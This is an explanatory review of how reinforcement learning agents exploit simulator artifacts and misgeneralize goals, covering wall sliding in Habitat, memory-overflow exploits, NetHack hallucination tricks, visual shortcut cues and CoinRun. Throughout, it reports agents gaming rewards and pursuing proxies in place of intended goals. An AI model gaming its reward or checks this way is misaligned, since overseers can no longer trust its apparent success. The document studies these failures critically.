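Some exploits have little to do with physics. Early builds of hide-and-seek had no boundary around the play area, so hiders picked up an object as a shield and ran away from the seekers indefinitely. The designers then added walls and a penalty of 10 for any agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square.

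The StarCraft II agents that let the game's built-in program fight their battles exploited a gap between that program and the software added for training. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team mistook rising rewards for progress. The researchers discovered the trick only when they looked at what the agents were doing.

Evolved programs have also exploited the limits of computer memory. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The score penalized high forces on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Almost immediately, evolution produced nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious. The controllers were applying forces too large for the computer to store, so the values rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. In the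 same year, a player evolved for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board learned to open with a move extremely far away. Opponents' programs expanded their copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited.

Feldt's case would be the most dangerous of these on real equipment. It was also the easiest to notice, because a hard problem had suddenly become trivial. Wall sliding decided the results of several navigation studies but attracted much less suspicion, because it looked like competent driving.

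### Nine navigation models in a real room

Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising anecdotes and chose 32 from about 90 submissions. Nobody counted the runs in which agents found nothing to exploit, so collections like this cannot show how common exploits are or how often they ruin a policy on a robot. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) measured performance both in Habitat, a simulator built from three-dimensional scans of real buildings, and on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera.

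Kadian and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train nine models to drive to a point given as a distance and direction. Each model trained for 500 million steps in 72 scanned buildings. The agent could turn, move forward 25 centimetres, or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. The models differed in their input (colour images, measured depth, or depth estimated from colour) and in the simulator settings used for training. None was trained in the test room, a laboratory of 6.5 by 10 metres with cardboard obstacles. The researchers arranged the obstacles in three ways, scanned each arrangement into Habitat, and set five routes through it. Each model ran every route three times on the robot and three times in the simulator, for a total of 405 runs on each. The robot runs took about 40 hours.

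To compare the two sets of results, they defined the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. If model *i* scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, it is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

$$\mathrm{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

A value near 1 means that policies that score better in simulation also tend to score better on the robot, but they may still transfer poorly. If three policies succeed 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time in simulation and 40, 30 and 20 percent in reality, the coefficient is exactly 1. An engineer could use that simulator to pick the best policy but not to predict its success rate on the robot.

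With the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, the SRCC for success was only 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their success on the robot varied widely. Kadian and colleagues traced much of the problem to how Habitat handles collisions. A simulated agent that hits a wall slides along it, whereas the real robot's bump sensor makes it stop. Sliding is a convention from video games, where it makes movement smoother for human players, and several other simulators also use it by default.

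Sliding also distorted the second score, SPL (success weighted by path length). SPL is the average score over all runs, where a failed run scores 0 and a successful run scores the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the agent's route, up to a maximum of 1. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to end. If an agent slid around a corner in one step, the program recorded a line through the wall, which was shorter than the agent's actual path.

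Kadian and colleagues then searched for settings that would make the simulator more predictive. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the simulated motors. The best combination, no sliding and no motor error, raised the SRCC from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL. Of the 36 pairs of models, the number whose order differed between simulation and reality fell from nine to five.

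The competition settings also had no motor error, so sliding was the only simulator setting that differed between the two results. Both results came from the same models, without retraining. Kadian and colleagues had made other changes beforehand, but these applied to both results. They matched the simulated agent's size and camera to the robot's, increased each turn from 10 to 30 degrees, shortened the time limit, and ended an episode after 40 collisions.

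Surprisingly, simulating motor error did not help, even though real motors are never exact. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their error model, based on another group's measurements of the robot, did not match conditions in the room. A realistic-sounding detail can make a simulator less predictive if it is wrong.

### Were the agents exploiting the walls?

Kadian and colleagues attribute the low correlation between simulated and real performance largely to agents that learned to exploit sliding. Their results support the narrower claim that sliding made simulator scores a poor predictor of real performance. When nearly every model scores close to 100 percent, small accidental differences determine the correlation, and a harder test would spread the scores out even if no agent had learned to exploit sliding.

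The correlations are also uncertain. With nine models, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first correlation and from 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. These intervals treat the models as independent, although several differ in only one respect. The researchers also chose the best of 22 settings using the same robot data on which they report the result. This inflates the reported result, much as simulation optimization bias inflates the score of the best-scoring policy.

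The scores of the individual models allow a more direct check, because three of the nine had trained with sliding and six without. These are the average SPL scores in the test room:

| Training settings | Real robot | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding, no motor error | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| No sliding, half motor error | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| No sliding, full motor error | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

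When Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off, the models trained with it lost 0.20. Those trained without sliding and with full motor error lost 0.18, even though they had no chance to learn to exploit it. Most of the benefit of sliding therefore seems to go to any agent that touches walls, whether or not it trained with sliding. On a larger set of scanned buildings the difference was a little clearer, with losses of 0.27 and 0.23 respectively.

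On the robot, the three models trained with sliding did as well as any other group on average. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which use the sliding trick fail disastrously in the real world, which may be true of particular manoeuvres but was not true of these models as a whole. The comparison is imperfect because every model trained without sliding also trained with motor error, which may have helped or hurt it. The best single model on the robot, at 0.74, used measured depth and had trained without sliding and with full motor error.

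### One switch and two image-navigation designs

Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, found a much larger effect of sliding, this time entirely in simulation. Their agent receives a photograph taken at the goal. It must avoid obstacles and work out where the goal is by comparing the photograph with its current view.

Earlier work had suggested that a small network, which stacks the two images and processes them together, could learn both skills from reward alone. It had reached 92 percent success, against 94 percent for DEBiT, a much larger network pretrained to estimate the relative position of two camera views. Monaci and colleagues noticed that the small network's code allowed sliding during collisions, while DEBiT's code did not. They retrained both under identical conditions. With sliding, the small network reached 83.6 percent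 and DEBiT 90.5 percent. Without it, DEBiT fell only to 81.7 percent but the small network fell to 31.7 percent, so most of the small network's success had depended on sliding.

The fall from 83.6 to 31.7 percent is not a measure of exploitation. Each figure comes from an agent that both trained and took its test under the same setting, and navigation without sliding is harder. An agent that hits a wall often gets stuck and has to turn before it can go on. To separate the causes, Monaci and colleagues also took agents that had trained with sliding and tested them without it:

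| Training | Test | Small network | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding | Sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| No sliding | No sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Sliding | No sliding | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Sliding, then more training without | No sliding | 65.7% | 79.6% |

When tested without sliding, the small network did better if it had trained with sliding. It scored 54.6 percent, 23 points more than the version trained under the more realistic no-sliding rule, and further training without sliding increased the lead to 34 points. Monaci and colleagues think the agent trained without sliding kept getting stuck and rarely reached the goal, so it had few chances to learn what the goal in the photograph looks like from nearby. Consistent with this, a separate network trained to read relative position from that agent's image-processing layers located the goal to within two metres and 20 degrees in 31.9 percent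 of cases, compared with 41.6 percent for the agent trained with sliding.

An agent can therefore learn a skill in an unrealistic simulator that would be too hard to learn in a realistic one. But training with sliding also left the agent with a bad habit. When it failed, it had usually run out of time far from the goal, stuck against an obstacle it had probably expected to slide along.

DEBiT gives a clearer measure of how much agents rely on sliding along walls, because it could already compare images and did not need sliding to learn how. When sliding was turned off, the agent trained with it fell 31 points, from 90.5 to 59.5 percent. A DEBiT agent trained without sliding reached 81.7 percent on the same test. So about 9 of the 31 points reflect the harder task, and the other 22 come from training with sliding on. Not all of those 22 points reflect exploitation. Some agents may have steered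 into walls on purpose to slide past them, while others may never have needed to learn how to get free.

### Failures without an exploit

A simulator can mislead researchers about policies that were never trained or run in it. *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) compared five networks that turn camera images into features for a robot policy, to test whether a popular simulated benchmark, CortexBench, could identify the best ones. The researchers trained policies to imitate demonstrations recorded on real robots for four manipulation tasks, such as picking up a bottle and opening a drawer. The correlation between the benchmark scores and the scores on real robots was −0.475. The robots' policies cannot have exploited a simulator, because they learned only from real demonstrations.

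The benchmark was a poor match for the robot tests. Some of its tasks only resembled the real ones, and it reported the best version of each policy found during training, which would be impractical to search for on a robot. When Silwal and colleagues built simulated copies of their own tasks, used the same number of demonstrations as on the robots, and tested the last version of each policy, the correlation rose to 0.895. Each point in these correlations is one network on one task, so the figures reflect how well the simulator ranks tasks by difficulty as well as how well it ranks networks.

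Predicting which network is best was much easier than transferring a policy from simulation to a real robot. When Silwal and colleagues trained the policies on simulated demonstrations and ran them on the robots, success at moving an arm to a position fell from 80–97 percent to zero for all five networks, and success at picking up a bottle also fell to zero. These policies learned by imitation, so they had no reward to exploit. They could still have relied on a cue in the simulated images, but the researchers also hadn't matched the simulator's dynamics or exact camera position to the real setup, and that alone may explain the failures.

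In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained policies in simulation to make a robot arm push a puck to the edge of a table. The policies saw no images, only four numbers giving the positions of the hand and the puck. The policies failed on the real arm, although the training had varied the table's friction and added noise to the observations. Even after further training on the real arm, none of six runs solved the task. Wagenmaker and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the dynamics of the simulation and those of the real arm. They report no exploit, but they did not look for one.

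They also constructed an example in which a single simulator error prevents transfer by hiding a good route from the agent, rather than by falsely rewarding a bad one. The example is a combination lock with two possible actions at each step. In the real lock, the best policy chooses the first action every time. The simulator is correct until the second-last step, where it gets the result of following that route wrong, so its best policy chooses the second action instead. On the real lock, this policy never comes near the point where the simulator was wrong, so it never collects the data that would correct the error. Adding random variation hardly helps, because if reaching that point takes 20 correct choices in a row, random actions succeed about once in a million attempts.

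For the puck task, Wagenmaker and colleagues also used the same imperfect simulator to train 15 policies to behave in varied ways near the solution. They ran these policies on the real arm to gather experience, then trained a final policy on that experience. The final policy solved the task in all six runs.

Other evidence points to ordinary simulator inaccuracies, which can change results even when the agent hasn't found a trick. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists several low-level choices that made a difference. In one assembly task, success on the real robot rose from 0 to 50 percent when the simulator modelled the timing of motor commands more realistically. In another comparison, switching contact engines reduced the error in an object's position and orientation by about two-thirds.

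### How much transfer failure is due to artifacts?

None of these studies can show what percentage of transfer failures artifacts cause overall. Attributing a failure to an artifact requires training one policy with it and another without it, then comparing them in the target setting. Monaci and colleagues did this for sliding, but only in simulation. For DEBiT, training with the wrong collision rule accounted for 22 of the 31 points lost, or about 70 percent. Exploitation explains at most that share, and the figure covers only one agent and one artifact. Kadian and colleagues came closest to this comparison on a physical robot, where models trained with sliding did no worse on average than the rest. The claim that artifacts cause most transfer failures therefore has little support so far. Wrong dynamics, mismatched cameras and badly matched tests can each cause complete failure without any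 artifact for the agent to exploit.

Many policies transfer despite such errors. Kadian and colleagues cite earlier work that used simulation to train real drones to avoid collisions and real legged robots to walk. The robotic fish reached its target in real water even though the simulator modelled its motor badly.

Silwal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train image-navigation agents in scans of 800 buildings, then ran them on a wheeled robot in an apartment the agents had never seen. The best agent succeeded in nine of ten attempts, compared with 60 percent in a simulated copy of the apartment. An agent whose image network had no pre-training succeeded in one of ten, compared with 35 percent in simulation. Both had trained in Habitat, the simulator where other agents had learned to slide along walls.

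## Do agents use visual artifacts as signs of reward?

Agents rely on visual features that merely accompany reward, but in almost every documented case the cue is an on-screen display, a habit of a game's built-in opponent, or something researchers planted. Clear cases of agents relying on accidental rendering glitches are very hard to find, and the best evidence that they could comes from image classifiers.

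### How much the Sonic scoreboard mattered

Song and colleagues trained an agent on a *Sonic* benchmark that rewards moving to the right. The benchmark has 47 training levels and 11 unseen test levels. They examined the trained agent with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer, as well as clouds and background textures.

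The scoreboard holds enough information to reach the training target, a reward of 5,000, because the agents that saw nothing else reached it. To test how much the scoreboard matters to an agent that sees the whole screen, Song and colleagues covered it with a black rectangle during training and measured the reward on unseen levels. The reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, while the standard deviation between runs was about 40.

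Hiding the scoreboard helped somewhat, but most of the problem remained. Reward on new levels stayed far below 5,000, although the figures are not strictly comparable because test runs start from various points within a level. The agents could still use the clouds or memorize the layout of each level.

### Why a clock can replace the game

A game is deterministic if the same action in the same state always has the same result:

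$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose an agent has found a sequence of button presses that completes a level. If it repeats them from the same start, the state at step *t* and the best next press will be the same as last time. The agent can then choose its action from *t* alone and ignore the obstacles. Random actions during training make *t* a less reliable predictor of the agent's position, but it becomes more reliable as the agent settles into a routine, as in Suau's corridor.

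A timer displays *t* directly. A scrolling background does nearly as well, because it moves left as the character moves right and so indicates how far the character has come. In a familiar level, that distance predicts the next obstacle. In a new level the background still measures distance, but the obstacles are elsewhere. (With 47 training levels, one timer reading fits many situations, so the *Sonic* agents presumably needed something else to tell the levels apart. The score may have helped.)

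*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time. As the ball approached, the saliency map was centred on the agent's own paddle and barely highlighted the ball. According to the paper, the agent hardly needs to watch the ball or the opponent because both move deterministically.

The score can also mislead an agent within a single game. In Breakout, a player who clears the wall of bricks gets a second, identical wall, and only the score on the screen differs. *Graying the black box* (2016) found that the score digits affected a network's estimates of future reward, and suggested that this might be why the best agents of the time stalled at around 450 out of 896 possible points. It proposed hiding the digits during training, much as Song and colleagues later did in *Sonic*.

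Video compression can unintentionally reveal when in a video a clip occurs. Common formats store an occasional complete picture, called a key frame, and mostly record changes in between. In one older format, MPEG-4 Part 2, widely used software inserts a key frame every 12 frames by default, which leaves a regular pattern in the images. In *Sparse in Space and Time*, Iashin, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained a network to guess where in a longer video a short clip begins, with 50 possible answers. The clip's content should not reveal this, so accuracy should have been about 2 percent, but it was well above that on MPEG-4 Part 2 video. The newer H.264 format, which spaces its key frames less regularly, revealed less about the clip's position. Some compressed audio also revealed when a clip began, even when the recording was random noise.

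An agent that received its images through such a video stream would see the same pattern. But a 12-frame cycle shows only a frame's place in the cycle, not the time since the episode began. The pattern would help the agent only if the task repeated on a matching cycle or the agent could count cycles.

### One task behind many pictures

*Sonic* levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so an agent can fail on a new one for several reasons. To isolate one of them, Song and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only what the agent sees. They call the resulting failure observational overfitting. On level θ, an agent in state *s* observes

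$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here *f* produces the part of the picture that follows the same rule on every level, such as the character and the obstacles. $g_\theta$ produces the part that also depends on the state but is displayed differently on each level, such as the background. The function *h* combines the two. The generalization gap is the policy's average return on the training levels minus its average return over all possible levels. Since the physics and the reward never change, a policy that ignores the output of $g_\theta$ gets the same average return on every level and has no gap.

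Song and colleagues' one-step control problem is the simplest case and has an exact solution. The state *s* is a random vector, the agent adds its action *a* to it, and the cost is ½‖*s* + *a*‖², so the best action is −*s*. The function *f* supplies a copy of *s* that all levels share, and $g_\theta$ supplies a copy specific to each level. The proof implies that a policy trained on *m* levels, starting from zero weights, takes *m*/(*m* + 1) of its action from the shared copy and 1/(*m* + 1) from the level's own copy. The shared copy contributes more because training on every level strengthens its weights, while only training on a given level strengthens the weights for that level's own copy.

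On a new level the policy cannot read the unfamiliar copy, so its action falls short by 1/(*m* + 1). The cost, as a fraction of the cost of doing nothing, is then about

$$\left(\frac{1}{m+1}\right)^2$$

which is 25 percent after one training level and 0.8 percent after ten. Starting from random weights adds a further error. More levels help this much because the proof assumes that each level's copy is unrelated to the others. They would not help with a rendering fault that looks the same on every training level, because training would treat that fault as part of *f*.

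In a longer control problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. This may be a problem for agents that learn from images, where irrelevant pixels often far outnumber relevant ones. On standard simulated control tasks, policies trained on ten levels improved noticeably on unseen levels in pole balancing and swimming, but not in some other tasks.

Song and colleagues also built an artificial version of the scoreboard-only test. They turned the state of a control problem into an image and showed networks only the level-specific part, so that a network could succeed only by memorizing each level. The smallest of three image networks could memorize 30 levels but not 50, a slightly larger one could memorize 2 but not 5, and the largest failed even with 2. The networks that memorized least performed best on new levels, in a similar artificial task and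 in the platform game CoinRun. Song and colleagues suspect that the design of the larger networks discourages memorizing.

### When the cue enters the reward

In all these experiments, the reward was correct and only the policy relied on the cue. But engineers often train a network to predict reward from people's judgments, and that network can also depend on a cue. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti call this reward confusion in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024).

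In their simplest task, an agent crosses a grid to a goal square while holding a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stays put. A reward model learns from pairs of recorded attempts, with a label for the better one in each pair. If *R*(ξ) is the total reward that the model predicts for attempt ξ, the model's probability that the first attempt is better is

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{e^{R(\xi_1)}}{e^{R(\xi_1)} + e^{R(\xi_2)}}$$

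In a successful recording, the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, so the water becomes calm just as it arrives. Chen and colleagues limited low-scoring attempts to 10 percent of the recordings because failures are costly to collect in practice. The recordings therefore included few examples of an agent standing still in the wrong place, and the labels gave the model little basis for distinguishing calm water from reaching the goal.

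They then trained a policy on the predicted reward. Suppose the model gives one point per step for being at the goal and one for calm water. In a 20-step episode, an agent that never moves earns 20 points. If the goal is 5 steps away, walking there and stopping earns 2 points for each of the remaining 15 steps, or 30 in total, which is better than standing still. If the goal is 12 steps away, walking there earns 16 points, so the best policy is to stand still.

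Whether this happened varied from run to run. In an empty grid, policies trained with the standard method averaged a true return of 12.9 (standard deviation 8.2) over five runs. Chen and colleagues' method, which chooses informative attempts and ranks them, averaged 18.1 (standard deviation 2.2). In a separate comparison with 25 runs of each method, the standard method failed six times and theirs twice, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08). The agents observed lists of numbers, with the ripples as an extra entry, so these results concern learned rewards in general rather than vision.

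A policy can rely on a cue without harm until something breaks the link between the cue and reward. Such reliance is more dangerous in a reward model because training then rewards the agent for breaking the link itself. If Chen and colleagues had trained the policy on the true reward, the agent would have received no reward for standing still in a corner.

Something similar has happened with images. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses Atari agents whose learned reward models gave credit for signs that reward was coming. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung, where the reward model already gave it credit, and stayed there.

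Hand-written reward code can also reward an agent for something that only looks like success. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the dungeon game NetHack whose task was to find a character called the Oracle. The reward code checked for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent. The agent learned to eat a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, during which monsters change their appearance at random, and waited for one to look like the Oracle. In Minecraft, another agent found a glitch that displays an item in the player's inventory that the player hasn't crafted, and the reward code counted the item. The display glitch is accidental, but this is still an exploit because the agent produced the glitch to collect reward.

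### Pasted edges and colour fringes

Experiments on image recognition come closer to testing rendering artifacts as cues. To make training images cheaply, researchers cut objects out of photographs and paste them onto new backgrounds. The software records where it pastes each object, so nobody has to label the images by hand. But pasting also leaves a faint seam that shows where the object is, and real photographs don't have this seam.

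*Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) reports that detectors trained on plainly pasted images performed poorly, although the seams look minor to a person. Blending the edges improved accuracy, though the images still looked imperfect. *DeePaste* (2021) uses a neural network to redraw the strip between object and background, aiming to make the detector learn the object's appearance instead of its border. The gain from blending suggests that detectors relied on the seams. Because accuracy alone does not show what a detector responds to, the gain could also mean that blended images more closely resemble real photographs.

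The evidence for colour fringes is more direct. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict which of eight positions one square patch of a photograph occupied relative to another. They hoped the network would have to learn about objects, for example that a cat's ear sits above its face. To prevent it from matching lines across the border instead, they left a gap of half a patch between the squares and shifted each one at random by up to seven pixels.

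The network learned another way to solve the puzzle, using colour fringes produced by the camera lens. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras this shrinks the green part of the image toward the centre. The resulting green and magenta fringes vary across the photograph, so a network that detects them can locate each patch, which makes the puzzle trivial. Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they found that patches the network treated as similar came from the same part of the frame, whatever they showed.

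To confirm it, they trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. On the 10 percent of images where it did best, the average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the green–magenta component from each pixel's colour *c* = (red, green, blue):

$$c' = c - \frac{c\cdot a}{a\cdot a}\,a, \qquad a = (-1, 2, -1)$$

The colour change is almost invisible to a person, but the error rose to 0.321. The comparison with guessing the centre makes the network look better than it is, because these were its best images and it could also have used their content (sky is usually at the top). The rise in error after the colour change is better evidence that the network used the fringes.

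Removing such a cue can weaken the network. *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017) found a network using the same fringes to solve a different puzzle. Training on a mixture of colour and grey images reduced the problem, but removing colour entirely made the network less useful for other tasks.

These results show that a network can learn from image flaws that people barely notice. An agent's network also learns by gradient updates, but it has less opportunity to use such flaws. A seam marks the correct answer in each training image, whereas a rendering flaw helps an agent only if it indicates which action to take. Flaws scattered at random around a room are therefore useless as cues. The nearest equivalent of a seam would be a target object that engineers insert into a scanned room and that the renderer lights differently from its surroundings. An agent could learn to look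 for the odd lighting.

Many agents also receive images with too little detail to show some artifacts. Standard Atari agents receive small black-and-white images, which contain no colour fringes. Robot policies often receive better images, and small details can affect what they do. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026) tested robot policies in a simulator with and without certain lighting effects. Without shiny highlights on a pot, a policy failed to put an eggplant into it. Without contact shadows, a policy could not determine whether a spoon was touching a towel. These highlights and shadows are real cues that a simulator may lack, rather than artifacts, but a policy that responds to them could presumably also learn to use a false shadow.

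### Has anyone caught an agent using an accidental glitch?

Most direct tests on robot policies use visual cues that researchers deliberately add. In the usual design, described in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), training always pairs instruction A with visual cue A and instruction B with visual cue B. The researchers then swap the cues and count how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the instruction. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) uses the camera angle as the cue, and one of its comparison models never succeeded when the angle no longer matched the task. These tests show that policies can rely on an irrelevant visual feature, but the researchers built the correlation into the training data.

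The closest unplanned case is Pong, where agents judge the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99 percent correlated. When they made the paddle invisible but left the opponent playing, trained agents fell to the level of random play. Agents that never received the paddle's position learned to play both versions, so the game had not become too hard.

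A rendering glitch may have contributed to the agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle. The ball flickers on the screen, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this made the paddle a more reliable guide. If so, the artifact pushed agents away from the real cue rather than acting as a cue itself. This explanation is uncertain because the agents whose decision rules they inspected received object positions extracted from the game's memory, not from the picture. The opponent's behaviour alone could explain the reliance. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reports that agents in a custom version of Pong learned much faster against an opponent that always follows the ball than against one that follows it only part of the time. It suggests that the faster learners used the paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was, and describes them as unsuitable for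 playing against people.

Scanned rooms contain many accidental visual flaws, but researchers describe them as obstacles for agents, not as reward cues. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) reports that scanning errors make objects harder to identify in simulated homes than in real ones. *NVSim* (2025), which builds navigation simulators from robot recordings, warns that visual debris on the floor hinders agents, and it smooths the floor's texture to remove the debris. *Habitat* (2019) rated scanned buildings from 0 to 5 and used only those rated 4 or higher, which would have removed many potential cues along with the obstacles.

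The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that agents ignore such glitches. According to *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026), robotics researchers paid little attention to shortcut learning until recently. An agent that relies on a glitch also looks competent for as long as the glitch is present. To detect this reliance, a researcher would have to suspect a particular glitch, fix it without changing anything else, and run the agent again.

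## What does an agent do when the artifact is missing?

In a target setting without the artifact, an agent that relied on it in training may fall back on a real feature that it also learned, lose its competence, act as if the artifact were still there, or competently pursue something that resembles the artifact. Only the last is goal misgeneralization. The outcome depends on what else the agent learned and on what the target setting contains, so a high score in the simulator does not predict which of these will happen.

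### Falling back on a real feature

An agent can fall back on the real feature only if training also gave that feature some influence over its actions, as it did for the sign in the two-door example. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found such an influence in π0.5, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The policy had learned from simulated demonstrations in which each object had a usual place. When the researchers swapped the requested object with another, the arm mostly went to the requested object's usual place, but by a strict count it reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts.

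Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes inside the network, one at a time. Blocking the route that matches the object's name to the camera image reduced the count from 29 to 0. Blocking the route that runs directly from the instruction to the movement raised it to 64. The image was therefore already guiding the arm, but the memorized place usually overrode it. In the original scenes, the model reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even without the direct route, so success there did not reveal the conflict. A related model, π0, never reached the moved object with either route blocked.

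### Losing competence

An agent that needs the artifact to control each movement cannot control its movements without it, as happened to the Pong agents when the opponent's paddle became invisible.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues altered 17 Atari games, mostly to make them easier. In one version of Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. Every type of agent they tested scored significantly lower across the altered games, while people adapted far better. The agents' competence evidently depends on incidental details in many games, although the scores do not show which details each agent relied on.

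Some researchers call such failures goal misgeneralization. *HackAtari* (2024) applies the term to the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies it to an agent that learned to walk past lava to a fixed square and got stuck when the lava or the square moved. The term usually means that an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, so it doesn't fit an agent that gets stuck. Pong is harder to classify if the opponent's paddle stays visible but stops following the ball, because an agent that lines up with it is still behaving coherently.

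### Carrying on as before

A policy can also behave as if the artifact were present because something else, such as the familiar scene, triggers the behaviour. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot model that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When the bottle was gone, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed the gripper on air. The model also made nearly the same movement when the bottle was back and the instruction was a string of random letters.

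*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) suggests a reason. The researchers recorded a network's internal activity during one task and inserted it during another. In all five models that take instructions, success at the second task collapsed, and the robot arm veered toward positions from the first task. The inserted activity seems to have encoded positions rather than a general idea such as "pick up the cup." The strength of the effect is uncertain for one model, GR00T, which showed it in 57 percent of cases by one measure and 6.7 percent by another.

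Agents that expect to slide along a wall in Habitat, and get stuck when sliding is off, probably belong here too.

### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

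The reward was correct throughout. The artifact was the coin's fixed position, which meant that "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training.

To see what the agents were heading for, the researchers let them pass through the wall at the end. The agents kept moving right in all 114 cases. PPO also trains a critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. In a single training run, the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being near the wall, both as substitutes for the coin.

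### Defining the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a definition that applies to any learning system. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits a different goal instead. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning makes it perform the task well. The model need not represent a goal internally. When they turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they class as a failure of capability.

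Langosco and colleagues propose a way to measure the difference. They compare two kinds of explanation for an agent's path τ. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function *R*, or it is following a fixed rule *d* that links observations to actions without any aim:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the prior weight of each explanation. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward but the first sum is larger than the second. The researchers tested the measure on paths they constructed in a grid world. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led straight to the goal's old position from any starting point, and 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they met one memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

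### How many exceptions does training need?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels, agents went for it far more reliably in the test, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20 percent of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

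The two percent threshold does not hold for every task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents to steer a mouse through mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, the agents kept heading for the corner until about 10 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in about 1 percent of levels was enough to correct the agents' behavior.

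They also prove that rare exceptions may not help. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended and unintended goals conflict in a share α of the training levels. A policy that perfectly pursues the unintended goal loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so

$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha\cdot 1 + (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 = \alpha$$

If training stops within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen. In a related result, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when goals have the same best policies throughout training, even perfect optimization may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal outside training.

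### Did the agents learn about the coin at all?

CoinRun agents seem to have learned little else to rely on when the artifact was missing. In Shah and colleagues' replication, agents trained with the coin in a fixed position scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible during testing.

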